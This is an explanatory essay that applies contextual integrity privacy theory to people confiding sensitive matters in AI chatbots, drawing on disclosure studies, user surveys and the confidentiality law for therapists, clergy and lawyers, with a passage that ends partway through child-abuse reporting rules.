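# Contextual integrity and intimate disclosures to general-purpose AI assistants

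## What contextual integrity says, and what happens when someone confides in a chatbot

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy which holds that people have privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the social setting in which they shared it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in a law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and developed it in a book, *Privacy in Context* (2010). Her first subject was surveillance in public places, such as by video cameras. Existing theories could not easily explain what could be wrong with watching people in plain view. Nissenbaum borrowed from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that social life divides into spheres, each with its own principles of justice. She argued that each sphere also has its own rules about information, and that a practice can break those rules even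 when nobody was keeping a secret.

A general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, is a chatbot that a company offers for any task, not as a therapy or companion product. People use these assistants to draft letters and fix code, but some also tell them about illness, sex, debts, lost faith or things they have done wrong. These are intimate disclosures, which people would normally make only to someone they trust. The company that runs the assistant, the provider, holds a record of the conversation, and contextual integrity offers a way to judge where that record may go.

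### Neither secrecy nor control

Many older definitions treat privacy either as a limit on what others can learn or as control over what they learn. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, include an example of each. Ruth Gavison defined privacy as a limitation of others' access to an individual, and Charles Fried defined it as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

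The first definition is flawed because it treats every useful exchange of information as a loss. If privacy means that information isn't shared, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up some privacy in return for treatment, and so does a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sees no loss in these exchanges, because the information goes where it should. The same reasoning applies to what people have already told someone. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum rejects the notion that information shared with one person is then "up for grabs" for everybody else.

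On the internet, control has mostly come to mean notice and choice, where a company publishes a policy and the user clicks to accept it. Nissenbaum calls this approach procedural because it permits any practice as long as people received notice and could refuse. Nissenbaum (2025) points out in the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which shares its title with the 2004 article, that this approach also leaves the decision to the people least able to foresee the consequences. Some appropriate flows of information also need no permission. Physicians must report certain diseases to public health officials whatever the patient prefers, and Nissenbaum defends this requirement in the 2010 book because it serves the aims of health care.

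Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, keep all three accounts of privacy, including the older definitions that others would discard, and treat each as picking out something people value. In their view, control matters because people shape their relationships by choosing what to reveal, and limits on access matter because a person may reasonably mind a stranger knowing something about her even if no harm follows. The point about access has some force for confessions, but contextual integrity can accommodate it only as one of the interests an analyst weighs.

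### Five parameters and a norm

Nissenbaum's unit of analysis is the flow, a single transfer of information from one party to another. She chose the word "flow" because it is neutral, whereas "share", "collect" and "disseminate" already imply a judgment. Five parameters describe a flow. Three are people or organisations: the sender, the recipient and the subject, whom the information is about. The fourth is the type of information. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent", "for payment" or "with a warrant".

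Contextual integrity identifies senders, recipients and subjects by their roles. The same woman is a patient in a clinic, a client in a law office and a congregant in church. Each of these settings is a context, with characteristic roles, activities, purposes and norms. Informational norms are written or unwritten rules about which flows of information are appropriate in a context. Nissenbaum gives some everyday examples in her lecture: an interviewer may not ask a job candidate's religion, travellers must show airport security staff the contents of their luggage on request, and friends do not ask each other what they paid for their apartments.

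All five parameters must be specified, because changing any one of them can turn a proper flow into an improper one. Nissenbaum gives the example of court records, which are "public" both on paper in a courthouse and online, but with very different recipients and conditions of access. She also reports two large surveys, run with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. When a description left out a parameter, people could interpret it differently. A question such as "Is it acceptable for an AI company to share chats?" is therefore close to useless, because it leaves out who receives the chats, what they contain and the terms on which they are shared.

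The five parameters describe how information moves but not how it is used. This gap matters for chatbots because a provider can put a conversation to a new use without sending it outside the company. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and in 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. She was worried about corporate takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data it could not lawfully have obtained by asking for it. An analyst who keeps to five parameters can treat an internal team that receives the conversation for a new purpose, such as advertising, as a new recipient in a new role.

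### Norms written as logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) turned part of the theory into formal logic so that software could check flows against norms. Its norms are either positive, describing a flow that may happen, or negative, setting a condition that a flow must meet if it happens.

In a simplified version of the notation, p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient, q the subject and t the type of information. The expression inrole(p₁, patient) means that p₁ is acting as a patient, ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "belongs to". A positive norm for health care then looks like this:

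> inrole(p₁, patient) ∧ inrole(p₂, doctor) ∧ (q = p₁) ∧ (t ∈ health information)

In words: a patient may give a doctor health information about himself or herself.

For a negative norm, HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, supplies an example. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, quote its rule that a health organisation needs an authorization before it uses or discloses psychotherapy notes. With → for "only if" and "once" for "at some earlier time", the part about disclosure becomes:

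> inrole(p₁, health organisation) ∧ inrole(q, patient) ∧ (t ∈ psychotherapy notes) → once(q authorized the disclosure)

Put simply, a health organisation may pass on a patient's psychotherapy notes only if the patient has already authorized it. The actual rule has exceptions, including one that lets the therapist who wrote the notes use them for treatment.

A flow passes the whole test when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. Writing P for positive norms, N for negative ones and ∨ for "or":

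> permitted = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

Because of this asymmetry, a new technology's information flows can fail simply because no norm permits them yet. A negative norm about psychotherapy notes does not affect a flow that contains none, but every flow needs a positive norm that allows it. A clinic that sends diagnoses to an advertiser therefore fails if no clause permits it, even though no clause mentions advertisers. Nissenbaum's wording is more lenient, since in 2019 she counted a flow as appropriate if it conforms to the norms "or at least" does not contravene them. The two readings give the same answer in a hospital, where many rules apply, but different answers for a chatbot, where few rules exist yet.

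In their logic, Datta and colleagues model a sequence of transmissions and what each party knows after each one, because telling someone something "in confidence" restricts what the recipient may do later. Nobody can tell when a secret is told whether the listener will keep it. For the same reason, they rely on audits of past conduct as well as access controls, and they leave some conditions, such as the purpose of a disclosure, to human judgment.

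Formal notation does not settle where the norms come from. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) translate users' privacy expectations into machine-readable rules. *GoldCoin* (2024), a project that uses contextual integrity to ground language models in privacy law, takes its norms from legal texts, on the argument that social expectations are subjective and hard to define. Statutes are easier to encode, but they contain little about the kind of conversations people now have with assistants.

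### How to judge a new flow

Suppose a clinic starts selling diagnoses to a company marketing a new drug. In Nissenbaum's procedure, the analyst first describes the practice as a flow of information. The clinic is the sender, the company is the recipient, the patient is the subject, a diagnosis is the type of information, and sale is the transmission principle.

The analyst then identifies the context. The 2010 book recommends a familiar level of generality, here "health care", with attention to narrower settings inside it such as a teaching hospital. In a more recent version of the procedure, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* puts the context first because flows get their meaning from it. This order has some merit, since an analyst can hardly call the subject a "patient" before deciding that the setting is medical.

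The next step is to compare the flow with the established norms. If it conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, as the clinic's sale clearly breaches medical confidentiality, the practice is a violation on its face, though further argument may still justify it. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call it a lacuna when no norm covers the flow. Both a breach and a lacuna require a full evaluation.

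The evaluation has three layers. The first is the interests of the people affected. Patients risk embarrassment or lost job opportunities, while the marketer gains buyers and some patients might hear of a useful drug. The second is wider moral and political values, such as autonomy, fairness and the balance of power between the parties. The third layer, the distinctive one, is the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid medical advice altogether, which endangers their own health and that of others. The sale therefore damages health care itself as well as individual patients. The purposes of health care can also favor disclosure over a patient's privacy, as when a physician reports an infectious disease.

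The procedure favors established norms by default, because Nissenbaum presumes that a long-standing norm reflects a settled compromise among many interests. She considers the objection that norms often last because they suit the powerful, but offers only the hope that a clear-eyed evaluation will expose such cases. The three layers also share no common scale, and she grants that people disagree about what health care is for, such as whether prevention matters more than cure. Two careful analysts can therefore follow every step and reach different verdicts, although they will know which step they disagree on.

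### The example disclosure

In an invented case, a mother opens a general-purpose assistant on her own account late one night. She types that she has started drinking again and that she drove her child to school after drinking. She could have told several people instead, and the table sets out each telling as an information flow.

| Recipient | Sender's role | Subjects | Type of information | Transmission principle |
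|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Patient | Mother and child | A relapse, and a risk to a child | In professional confidence, with exceptions for danger |
| Priest | Penitent | Mother and child | A sin | Under the seal of confession |
| Lawyer | Client | Mother and child | Facts about a possible offence | In confidence, to obtain legal advice |
| Friend | Friend | Mother and child | Trouble at home | In trust, by custom |
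| Provider | User | Mother and child | The text of a chat, with its time and the account it came from | On the terms of the provider's policies |

Her words are the same in every row, but the type of information changes with the setting. Therapists, clergy and lawyers owe duties of confidentiality that long predate computers, and friends have their own understanding about such talk. Nissenbaum uses a priest repeating a confession as a textbook example of a violation. The provider's terms differ from these norms because the provider wrote them itself, and people dispute which context's norms should govern a general-purpose tool.

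The table also simplifies the chatbot case, which has two recipients. The mother addresses her message to the software, which must process it to reply. The company that keeps the record also receives it, though she may not be thinking about the company. A therapist usually both listens and writes the notes, and one duty covers both. Talking to an assistant feels like talking to a confidant, but the company's terms determine what happens to the conversation.

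Register and colleagues make a similar division between AI agents diminishing privacy directly, by acquiring information, and indirectly, by making it available to companies and other third parties. They also separate "weak access", in which someone or something merely acquires the information, from "strong access", in which another subject perceives or understands it. They leave open whether software is capable of strong access. By these definitions, a company has weak access to a stored chat that no employee has opened, and gains strong access when an employee reads it. Storage can still cause harm without strong access, since an algorithm can use the information to turn down a mortgage application without any human reading it.

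The record may also yield facts the mother never typed. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which higher-order information feeds on lower-order information. A provider's software might derive a label such as "probable alcohol dependence" from one message and its timestamp. A norm that covers the message may not cover the label. Some scholars conclude that categories like "health data" no longer mean much because such inferences are so powerful. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, answer that this conclusion accepts exaggerated claims about AI. They would keep the type of information as one parameter and judge it together with the actors and the purposes.

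The child is a subject of the information in every row but takes part in none of the conversations. The mother's consent can cover, at most, her own interests. A parent usually consents on a child's behalf, but this mother is describing something she did that put the child at risk, so their interests may diverge. A report to the authorities might protect the child but lead to the mother losing her licence or custody. It might also discourage other parents in her position from telling anyone. An evaluation has to count the child's interest both in being safe and in having a mother who is willing to ask for help.

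Any use of the conversation other than answering her is a secondary use. These could include training new models, targeted advertising, memory that carries over into later chats, safety review by software and staff, reports to the police, and disclosure in a lawsuit. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists model training and targeted advertising among the sources of the data's commercial value.

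## What people tell assistants and what they expect to happen to it

Only the providers have complete records of what people tell assistants. Outside researchers rely on chats that users donated or published, and on surveys and interviews. None of these sources is representative, but together they give a rough idea of how much people confide and what they think happens to that information.

### How much people disclose

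An early source was WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its creators offered free access to people who agreed to have their chats collected and shared. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 of the English-language conversations, with no more than one per IP address. A commercial tool for detecting identifying details flagged something in more than 70% of the sample. That figure is a poor measure of how often people confide in assistants, because the tool also flags organisations, fictional characters and some fragments of code.

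The researchers therefore had GPT-4 label sensitive topics as well. It marked 6.3% of the conversations as sexual or erotic, 4.1% as concerning healthcare and 2.0% as concerning emotions or mental health. When the researchers checked a sample of these labels by hand, 87% were right on average. WildChat required no account, though, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it for erotic stories and other requests that could have gotten them banned from OpenAI's own service.

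More recent figures come from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which counts turns, or single messages within a conversation. Health information appeared in 11.7% of turns and information about family or friends in 12.8%. When people treated ChatGPT as a companion, more than 35% of turns revealed something personal, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users which subjects they had discussed with it. Nearly half named health or wellness, and about a quarter named mental health support.

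| Subject | Share of conversations (Mireshghallah and colleagues) | Share of turns (*Bowling with ChatGPT*) | Share of people (Tran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4.1% | 11.7% | 47.0% |
| Mental health or feelings | 2.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| Family, friends or relationships | 3.3% | 12.8% | 21% |
| Money | 7.2%, with corporate matters | – | 35.3% |
| Sex | 6.3% | – | 6% |
| Religion | 0.7%, with politics | – | 9% |

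The columns differ so much partly because the first counts conversations and the last counts people. Someone who asks about a lump once and about spreadsheets two hundred times adds only one conversation to the health total in the first column, but in the last they count as much as someone who asks about health every day. The last column matters more for privacy, since a single disclosure is enough to do harm. However, its figures depend on what people are willing to admit, and Tran's respondents reported much less sexual roleplay than researchers have found in chat logs.

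### Chats that became public by accident

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let users share a conversation with someone else by creating a link to it. Search engines indexed many of the linked pages, and web archives kept copies. Tran and colleagues recount that in August 2025, researchers discovered passport numbers, medical records and employment histories in ChatGPT conversations that people could find through Google. After a public outcry, the companies began working to remove the pages from search results.

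*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed users' messages in 100,342 shared conversations, mostly from ChatGPT, that were collected that same month. The researchers first masked items with a fixed format, such as email addresses, and then had a language model on their own machine check the remaining text for private data. It found some in 8.1% of the conversations. Most of the findings were locations and personal profiles, and only 3.6% were health information. The researchers rated about 23% of the findings as high or critical risk.

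The 8.1% rate is far below the 70% in *Trust No Bot*, mainly because Mollaeefar and colleagues tried to count only details about private individuals. They regard their figure as a lower bound, since people had chosen which chats to share. Their categories also leave out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, which they thought too subjective to code. When three experts reviewed 200 of the conversations, they found that the model had missed 31% of those containing private data.

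Longer chats contained more private data. Among the 2,036 longest, 20% included some, and 60% of the private details came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers allow that people may grow more comfortable as they go on, or may reach the point where the task needs specifics. The method may inflate the 60% figure. It divides a message's position by the number of messages, so if the count starts at one, everything in a chat that consists of a single message, such as a long pasted document, falls in the last quarter.

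In terms of contextual integrity, the indexing changed the recipient. Suppose the mother in the example disclosure sends her sister a link to her conversation about drinking. She chose only her sister as the recipient, but the indexing made the conversation available to anyone using the search engine. Under notice and choice, her click on "share" might still count as permission.

### Why people say more to a chatbot

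Part of the reason people confide in assistants predates language models. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* reviews experiments in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer reported less fear of disclosing and tried less hard to make a good impression. The review also cites contrary findings from health care, where distrust of algorithms may outweigh the relief of not being judged.

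It is less clear whether a more human-like design draws out still more disclosure. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) ran an online experiment with 222 participants, varying how human the chatbot seemed and observing what people actually disclosed. Much earlier work had asked only what people would be willing to disclose. Human-like design could make the chatbot feel socially closer, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. Trust in the chatbot did not necessarily lead to disclosure. Privacy concerns reduced disclosure, but less so when the information was highly sensitive.

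That last result matters most here because it means people's worries restrain them least where they have most to lose. This is probably because someone with a serious problem can't get help without describing it. The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about studies of intentions. According to *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, a counselling agent built on a language model made students more willing to disclose, partly because they felt it was working with them. That willingness may not predict what they would type.

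People can confide in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Almost all described the empathy as simulated, and almost all said it led them to share more. They valued being understood, getting useful advice and having the chatbot recall what they had said before. One participant found it easier to open up because the chatbot's lack of real feelings removed the embarrassment. Reminding people that "this is only a machine" might therefore do little to make them more careful. The study can't show how common these reactions are because it included only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot.

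Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika. Many trusted the bot but not the company behind it. One user thought a bot was safer than a friend because "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". The user was right that the bot wouldn't gossip, but the company still had the conversation. Many participants were more guarded with general-purpose assistants, and one compared ChatGPT to a "very intelligent box". Findings about companion apps may therefore overstate how freely people talk to general-purpose assistants.

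Some people also have nobody else to tell. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. About half described professional help as too expensive or otherwise inaccessible. One was a transgender woman in a rural area with no friends nearby, few therapists and bad experiences with those she had seen.

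### What people think happens to the record

Seven of the 21 people in that study believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their chats. HIPAA generally does not, because it applies to certain health care organisations and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms of use contained something similar. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used what they said, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. A few of Cao and colleagues' interviewees assumed that a company offering an empathic chatbot would take more care of their data.

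Other people expect too little protection, or misunderstand the controls they have:

- In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants believed that a chatbot's memory feature feeds their conversations straight into the training of the model.
- *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes people who took "local-only processing" to be about whether their chats appeared on their other devices. Some also feared that their disclosures might turn up in a stranger's chat.
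- Among 18 women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, 15 expected the company to keep copies of anything they deleted. Some thought that the way to delete a conversation was to ask the chatbot to do it.

Some of these beliefs are partly right. Language models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them, so what a user says could turn up in a stranger's chat if the provider trains on conversations. Whether deleted chats survive depends on the provider. The studies are small, so they show that some users hold these beliefs but not how many.

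In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and found that most did not know they could opt out of having OpenAI train on their conversations. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites later work in which many people still misjudged what opting out and deleting would do.

### What 300 users thought of sharing

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States about which uses of chat data they accept, with contextual integrity as the framework. Of these respondents, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked chats as more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

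The main part of the survey was an experiment with short stories, or vignettes. Each told the respondent that their ChatGPT conversations had gone to some recipient. Seven details varied at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big tech company
- its location: the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as training AI, advertising or fighting terrorism
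- the content: all conversations, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions
- whether the respondent was asked for consent in advance, was informed of the collection or was not informed
- whether the conversations were anonymized
- whether identifying details were removed

Together these allow 10,080 different stories. Each respondent read 30 and rated every one on two scales from 0 to 100, for how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them. That gave 9,000 judgments on each scale. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that, in words, has this form:

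> rating = baseline + effect of each detail in the story + the respondent's own tendency + chance

In the baseline story, a US hospital receives all the conversations to improve people's experience with AI, after asking for consent, anonymizing the text and removing identifying details. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of changing one detail of that story. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

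| Change from the baseline story | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent not informed of the collection | −4.15 (0.76) | +2.42 (0.73) |
| Respondent informed, but not asked for consent | −0.37 (0.71) | +0.23 (0.71) |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.36 (0.58) | +1.12 (0.58) |
| Identifying details not removed | −2.03 (0.59) | +2.33 (0.58) |
| Big tech company instead of a hospital | +1.28 (1.07) | +0.18 (1.12) |
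| Advertising instead of improving AI | −0.71 (1.17) | +0.08 (1.17) |
| Only health conversations instead of all | −0.44 (0.86) | +1.26 (0.89) |

The three safeguards made a difference, although the effect of anonymization on concern narrowly missed statistical significance. No recipient, purpose or type of content had a detectable effect on either scale, and Tran and colleagues report the same for location. They conclude that people judge the sharing of chats by its procedures, and above all by whether someone asked them first.

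The estimates support a weaker conclusion. Respondents objected to not being informed, but they rated being informed about as highly as being asked. The finding labelled "consent" therefore mostly reflects an objection to secrecy. The effects are also small. Ratings of appropriateness had a standard deviation of 31 points, and the largest effect is only about an eighth of that. The baseline story, with every safeguard in place, has a predicted score of 41, which is still on the "inappropriate" side of the midpoint. Removing all three safeguards lowers it to about 34.

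### What the missing effects mean

The result seems inconsistent with contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient and the type of information matter, because these respondents rated an insurance company much like a hospital. The standard errors are small enough to rule out a large average difference between the tech company and the hospital (the plausible range is roughly −1 to +3 points), so a small sample can't explain the result.

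A defender of the theory could reply that people reject the sharing of chats in general. The average story scored 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. In the formal version of the theory, a flow is appropriate only if a norm permits it. If no such norm yet exists for chatbot data, sharing it is equally inappropriate whoever the recipient is. This reply is consistent, but if the theory is compatible both with differences between recipients and with no differences, neither result is strong evidence for it.

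The respondents' other answers are also evidence against a blanket rejection. Tran and colleagues asked how willing people were to have their chat history used for particular purposes, again on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 62.9 for more personalized chatbot responses, 47.7 for better search results and 26.6 for making their own social media posts more popular. These averages span 36 points, whereas no purpose in the stories changed the appropriateness score by as much as two points. The two sets of questions differ, since these concern willingness and offer the user a benefit. Still, the same people clearly distinguished between uses when asked about each one separately.

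The design of the stories may explain this. Each story gave the recipient, location and purpose in one long opening sentence, while each safeguard had its own short sentence near the end. By the twentieth story, respondents could easily have been skimming for the parts that stood out. In a pilot, the researchers required people to spend at least five seconds on each story. The survey then took noticeably longer and participants liked it less, which suggests some had been moving on faster than that. The researchers dropped the rule and instead discarded responses from anyone who finished the whole survey in under nine minutes. Careless reading would shrink every effect, including those of the safeguards.

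A more basic problem, which careful reading would not fix, is that contextual integrity makes claims about combinations of details, but the survey paired recipients with purposes at random. A hospital would normally use conversations to assess mental health, for example, but not to personalize advertising. The survey's "hospital" effect averages over sensible and absurd pairings, so real differences can cancel out. Tran and colleagues did not test whether recipient, purpose and content interact, and they acknowledge that their method could not isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives.

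The missing effects therefore show that no recipient or purpose made sharing generally acceptable, but they leave the theory's main claim largely untested. A better test would use fewer stories, with plausible combinations, and make sure people read them.

### Whether expectations or behavior can settle the matter

Even a perfect survey would not establish which uses are legitimate, partly because "expect" can mean either to predict something or to feel entitled to it. The two differed among Tran's respondents, who on average doubted that their chats would stay private but still rated sharing them as inappropriate. If legitimacy depended on what people predict, a company could make any practice legitimate by continuing it until nobody was surprised.

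People's sense of what they are entitled to is better evidence, but it sometimes rests on mistakes. A user who thinks HIPAA covers her chats might change her mind about what she is entitled to on learning that it does not, or she might conclude that the law ought to cover them. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues thought that sensitive health information deserved the same protection whether a person gave it to a chatbot or a counselor. That view does not depend on current law, so learning what the law says would not undermine it.

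Surveys of users also leave out the people those users talk about. Zhang and colleagues read 200 published ChatGPT conversations and found that users disclosed details about others as well as themselves. The child in the example disclosure has a great deal at stake but would never appear in a sample of ChatGPT users. In Nissenbaum's procedure, surveys can help identify existing norms and some of the interests involved, but the analyst must still weigh those interests and ask what the context is for.

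Confiding in an assistant does not necessarily show that people accept the terms, even if behavior can seem more reliable than opinion. People call their chats sensitive and go on confiding, a gap between stated concern and behavior that researchers call the privacy paradox. In Tran's survey, 82% of respondents rated chats as sensitive and 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, so at least 29% must have done both.

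In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, 11 participants took no precautions. Five of them hoped their conversations would help improve AI, including one who wanted to spare others what she had gone through. Seven saw possible harms but thought the immediate relief was worth more. Five saw no point in trying to protect themselves. A record of their chats would not show which of these views they held, and some held more than one.

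Acceptance also requires a real alternative, and for someone who can't afford a therapist, the alternative may be telling no one. Refusing a particular use can also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues found that opting out of training needlessly made ChatGPT less useful. In Zhang and Zhu's experiment, privacy concerns had less influence on behavior when the information was highly sensitive. Behavior is therefore a particularly poor measure of what people accept when they make intimate disclosures.

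Finally, a disclosure is evidence about only one flow of information. The mother typed her message because she was willing to give the software what it needed to answer her. That doesn't show whether she would also let the company use the message for advertising, just as a patient who describes her symptoms has not agreed to have that information sold. Behavior would show that users accept a secondary use only if they knew about it, could refuse it without losing the assistant, and still allowed it.

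## Confidentiality owed by therapists, clergy and lawyers

Contextual integrity favors established norms by default, and therapists, clergy and lawyers have the most developed norms about confessions. Courts, churches and legislatures have long argued over who else may learn of a confession and what the listener may do with it, and they settled on different rules for each profession. Most of the examples come from US law, with Canada and Germany for contrast.

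### Silence and testimony

A duty of confidentiality is a professional's obligation not to reveal what a client has said. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep a confidential communication out of legal proceedings. The duty forbids a therapist to discuss a client with friends or journalists, but it doesn't by itself stop a judge from ordering the therapist to testify. According to the official comments to Minnesota's rules for lawyers, privilege applies when a lawyer may be legally compelled to testify or produce evidence, and the duty of confidentiality applies in other situations.

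Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker in Illinois, had a duty to keep her clients' disclosures confidential but could not count on a privilege to withhold them in court. In June 1991 an on-duty police officer, Mary Lu Redmond, shot and killed Ricky Allen, and she later had about 50 counselling sessions with Beyer. Illinois law made the sessions confidential, and privileged in Illinois courts. But Allen's estate sued in federal court, where judges disagreed about whether any such privilege existed, and the trial judge ordered Beyer to hand over her notes. She and Redmond refused. The judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the estate $545,000.

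The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The justices remarked that an Illinois court would surely have upheld the privilege, at least for the state-law claim. Beyer, the therapist, therefore owed her client the same duty of confidentiality in either court, but only the federal judge could order her to breach it.

### What justifies a privilege

Courts presume that anyone with relevant evidence must give it, so every privilege is an exception that someone has to defend. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence in the early twentieth century, thought a communication deserved a privilege only if it met four conditions:

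1. The speaker made it in the confidence that the listener would not disclose it.
2. Confidentiality is essential to the relationship between the two.
3. The community believes it should foster that relationship with care.
4. Disclosure would injure the relationship more than it would help the court decide the case correctly.

Wigmore thought that lawyers and priests met these conditions but doctors did not, partly because sick people would describe their symptoms anyway.

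His second and fourth conditions depend on the prediction that clients would keep quiet if they knew a court could hear what they said, so that neither the professional nor the court would learn anything. American courts give this as their main justification for privilege. The prediction can be tested, and the justification would not support a privilege that changed nobody's behavior.

The other main justification is that some relationships deserve respect in themselves. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish the lawyer's privilege, which he thought mostly helped the guilty, but he defended an exemption for Catholic confession. He considered it a kind of religious persecution to force a priest to choose between prison and his faith. The American law professor David Louisell argued in the 1950s that privileges protect a person's freedom from intrusion into certain relationships,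 regardless of how the privileges affect what courts learn. Surveys cannot refute this argument, but it does not explain which relationships to protect, since many people value their mothers and friends more than their lawyers.

In Nissenbaum's procedure, the prediction that people will stay silent without confidentiality falls under the purposes of the context, because it concerns whether therapy or legal advice can still work. The argument that confidentiality respects the person falls under wider moral values. A confidentiality rule is better justified when both arguments support it, as they arguably do for confession.

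### Therapists

In *Jaffee*, seven of the nine justices recognized a federal privilege for psychotherapy. A doctor can often treat a physical ailment using an examination and tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say, so even the possibility of disclosure may impede treatment. The justices argued that the privilege would deprive courts of little evidence, because without it patients would not make most of the damaging admissions that litigants hope to find in a therapist's notes. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege, and a state's promise of confidentiality would have little value if a federal court could ignore it.

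The lower appeals court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because patients have to know in advance whether a conversation is protected, and "an uncertain privilege" is little better than none. Canadian courts do decide case by case, applying Wigmore's four conditions to confidential relationships, including those with therapists and clergy. In *M. (A.) v. Ryan* (1997), a woman had sued a psychiatrist for sexual assault, and he sought the notes of the psychiatrist she saw afterwards. Canada's Supreme Court let his lawyers and experts read some of the notes but did not let him read them. The Canadian method lets courts control the flow of information more precisely, by recipient and purpose, but a patient can't know when she speaks what the limits will be.

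Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, accepted that therapy is valuable but doubted that privilege does much to support it. He wrote that people had always taken their troubles to parents, siblings, best friends and bartenders, none of whom had a privilege. If patients won't speak candidly without one, he asked, how did psychotherapy thrive before the privilege existed? He also thought it unfair for an officer to deny wrongdoing in court while getting the benefits of admitting it to a therapist. In his view, the privilege would harm people who could no longer prove valid claims or defenses.

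His argument about the exceptions was strong. At the time, the privilege for social workers in Delaware and Idaho did not cover communications about a "harmful act", and most states that had such a privilege excluded information about child abuse. The majority left the limits of its own privilege to later cases, although it expected the privilege not to apply where only a therapist's disclosure could avert serious harm. The new federal rule was therefore less certain than it needed to be for the majority's own argument to hold.

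Patients can waive the privilege, even unintentionally. According to *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, they can do so by voluntarily telling a third party what was said in therapy or by testifying about it.

#### Psychotherapy notes

HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes more strictly than the patient's medical file. These notes are the therapist's own record or analysis of a session, provided the therapist keeps them separate from the file. Prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis or the patient's progress don't count as psychotherapy notes.

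A clinic may use the ordinary file for treatment, billing and its own operations without asking the patient. It needs the patient's authorization even to send psychotherapy notes to an insurer. Besides the exception for the therapist who wrote them, the clinic may use the notes without authorization to train student therapists under supervision or to defend itself if the patient sues. It may also disclose them where another law requires it or to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

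HIPAA's extra protection for psychotherapy notes depends partly on where the therapist records something. "Drove her son to school after drinking" has that protection in the separate notes but not in a progress summary in the main file. In the terms of contextual integrity, the type of information includes the form in which it is kept. HIPAA also gives patients no right to read psychotherapy notes, so the purpose of the protection is more to let therapists work through their thoughts in writing than to give patients control.

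#### Reporting child abuse and warning victims

Every state requires certain people to report child abuse, according to a survey of state laws by the Child Welfare Information Gateway, a US government service. In Washington State, they include psychologists, nurses, pharmacists and school staff, who must contact the police or the child welfare department when they have reasonable cause to believe a child has suffered abuse or neglect. They don't need the patient's consent or proof that the abuse happened. Failing to report is a crime punishable by up to 364 days in jail and a $5,000 fine.

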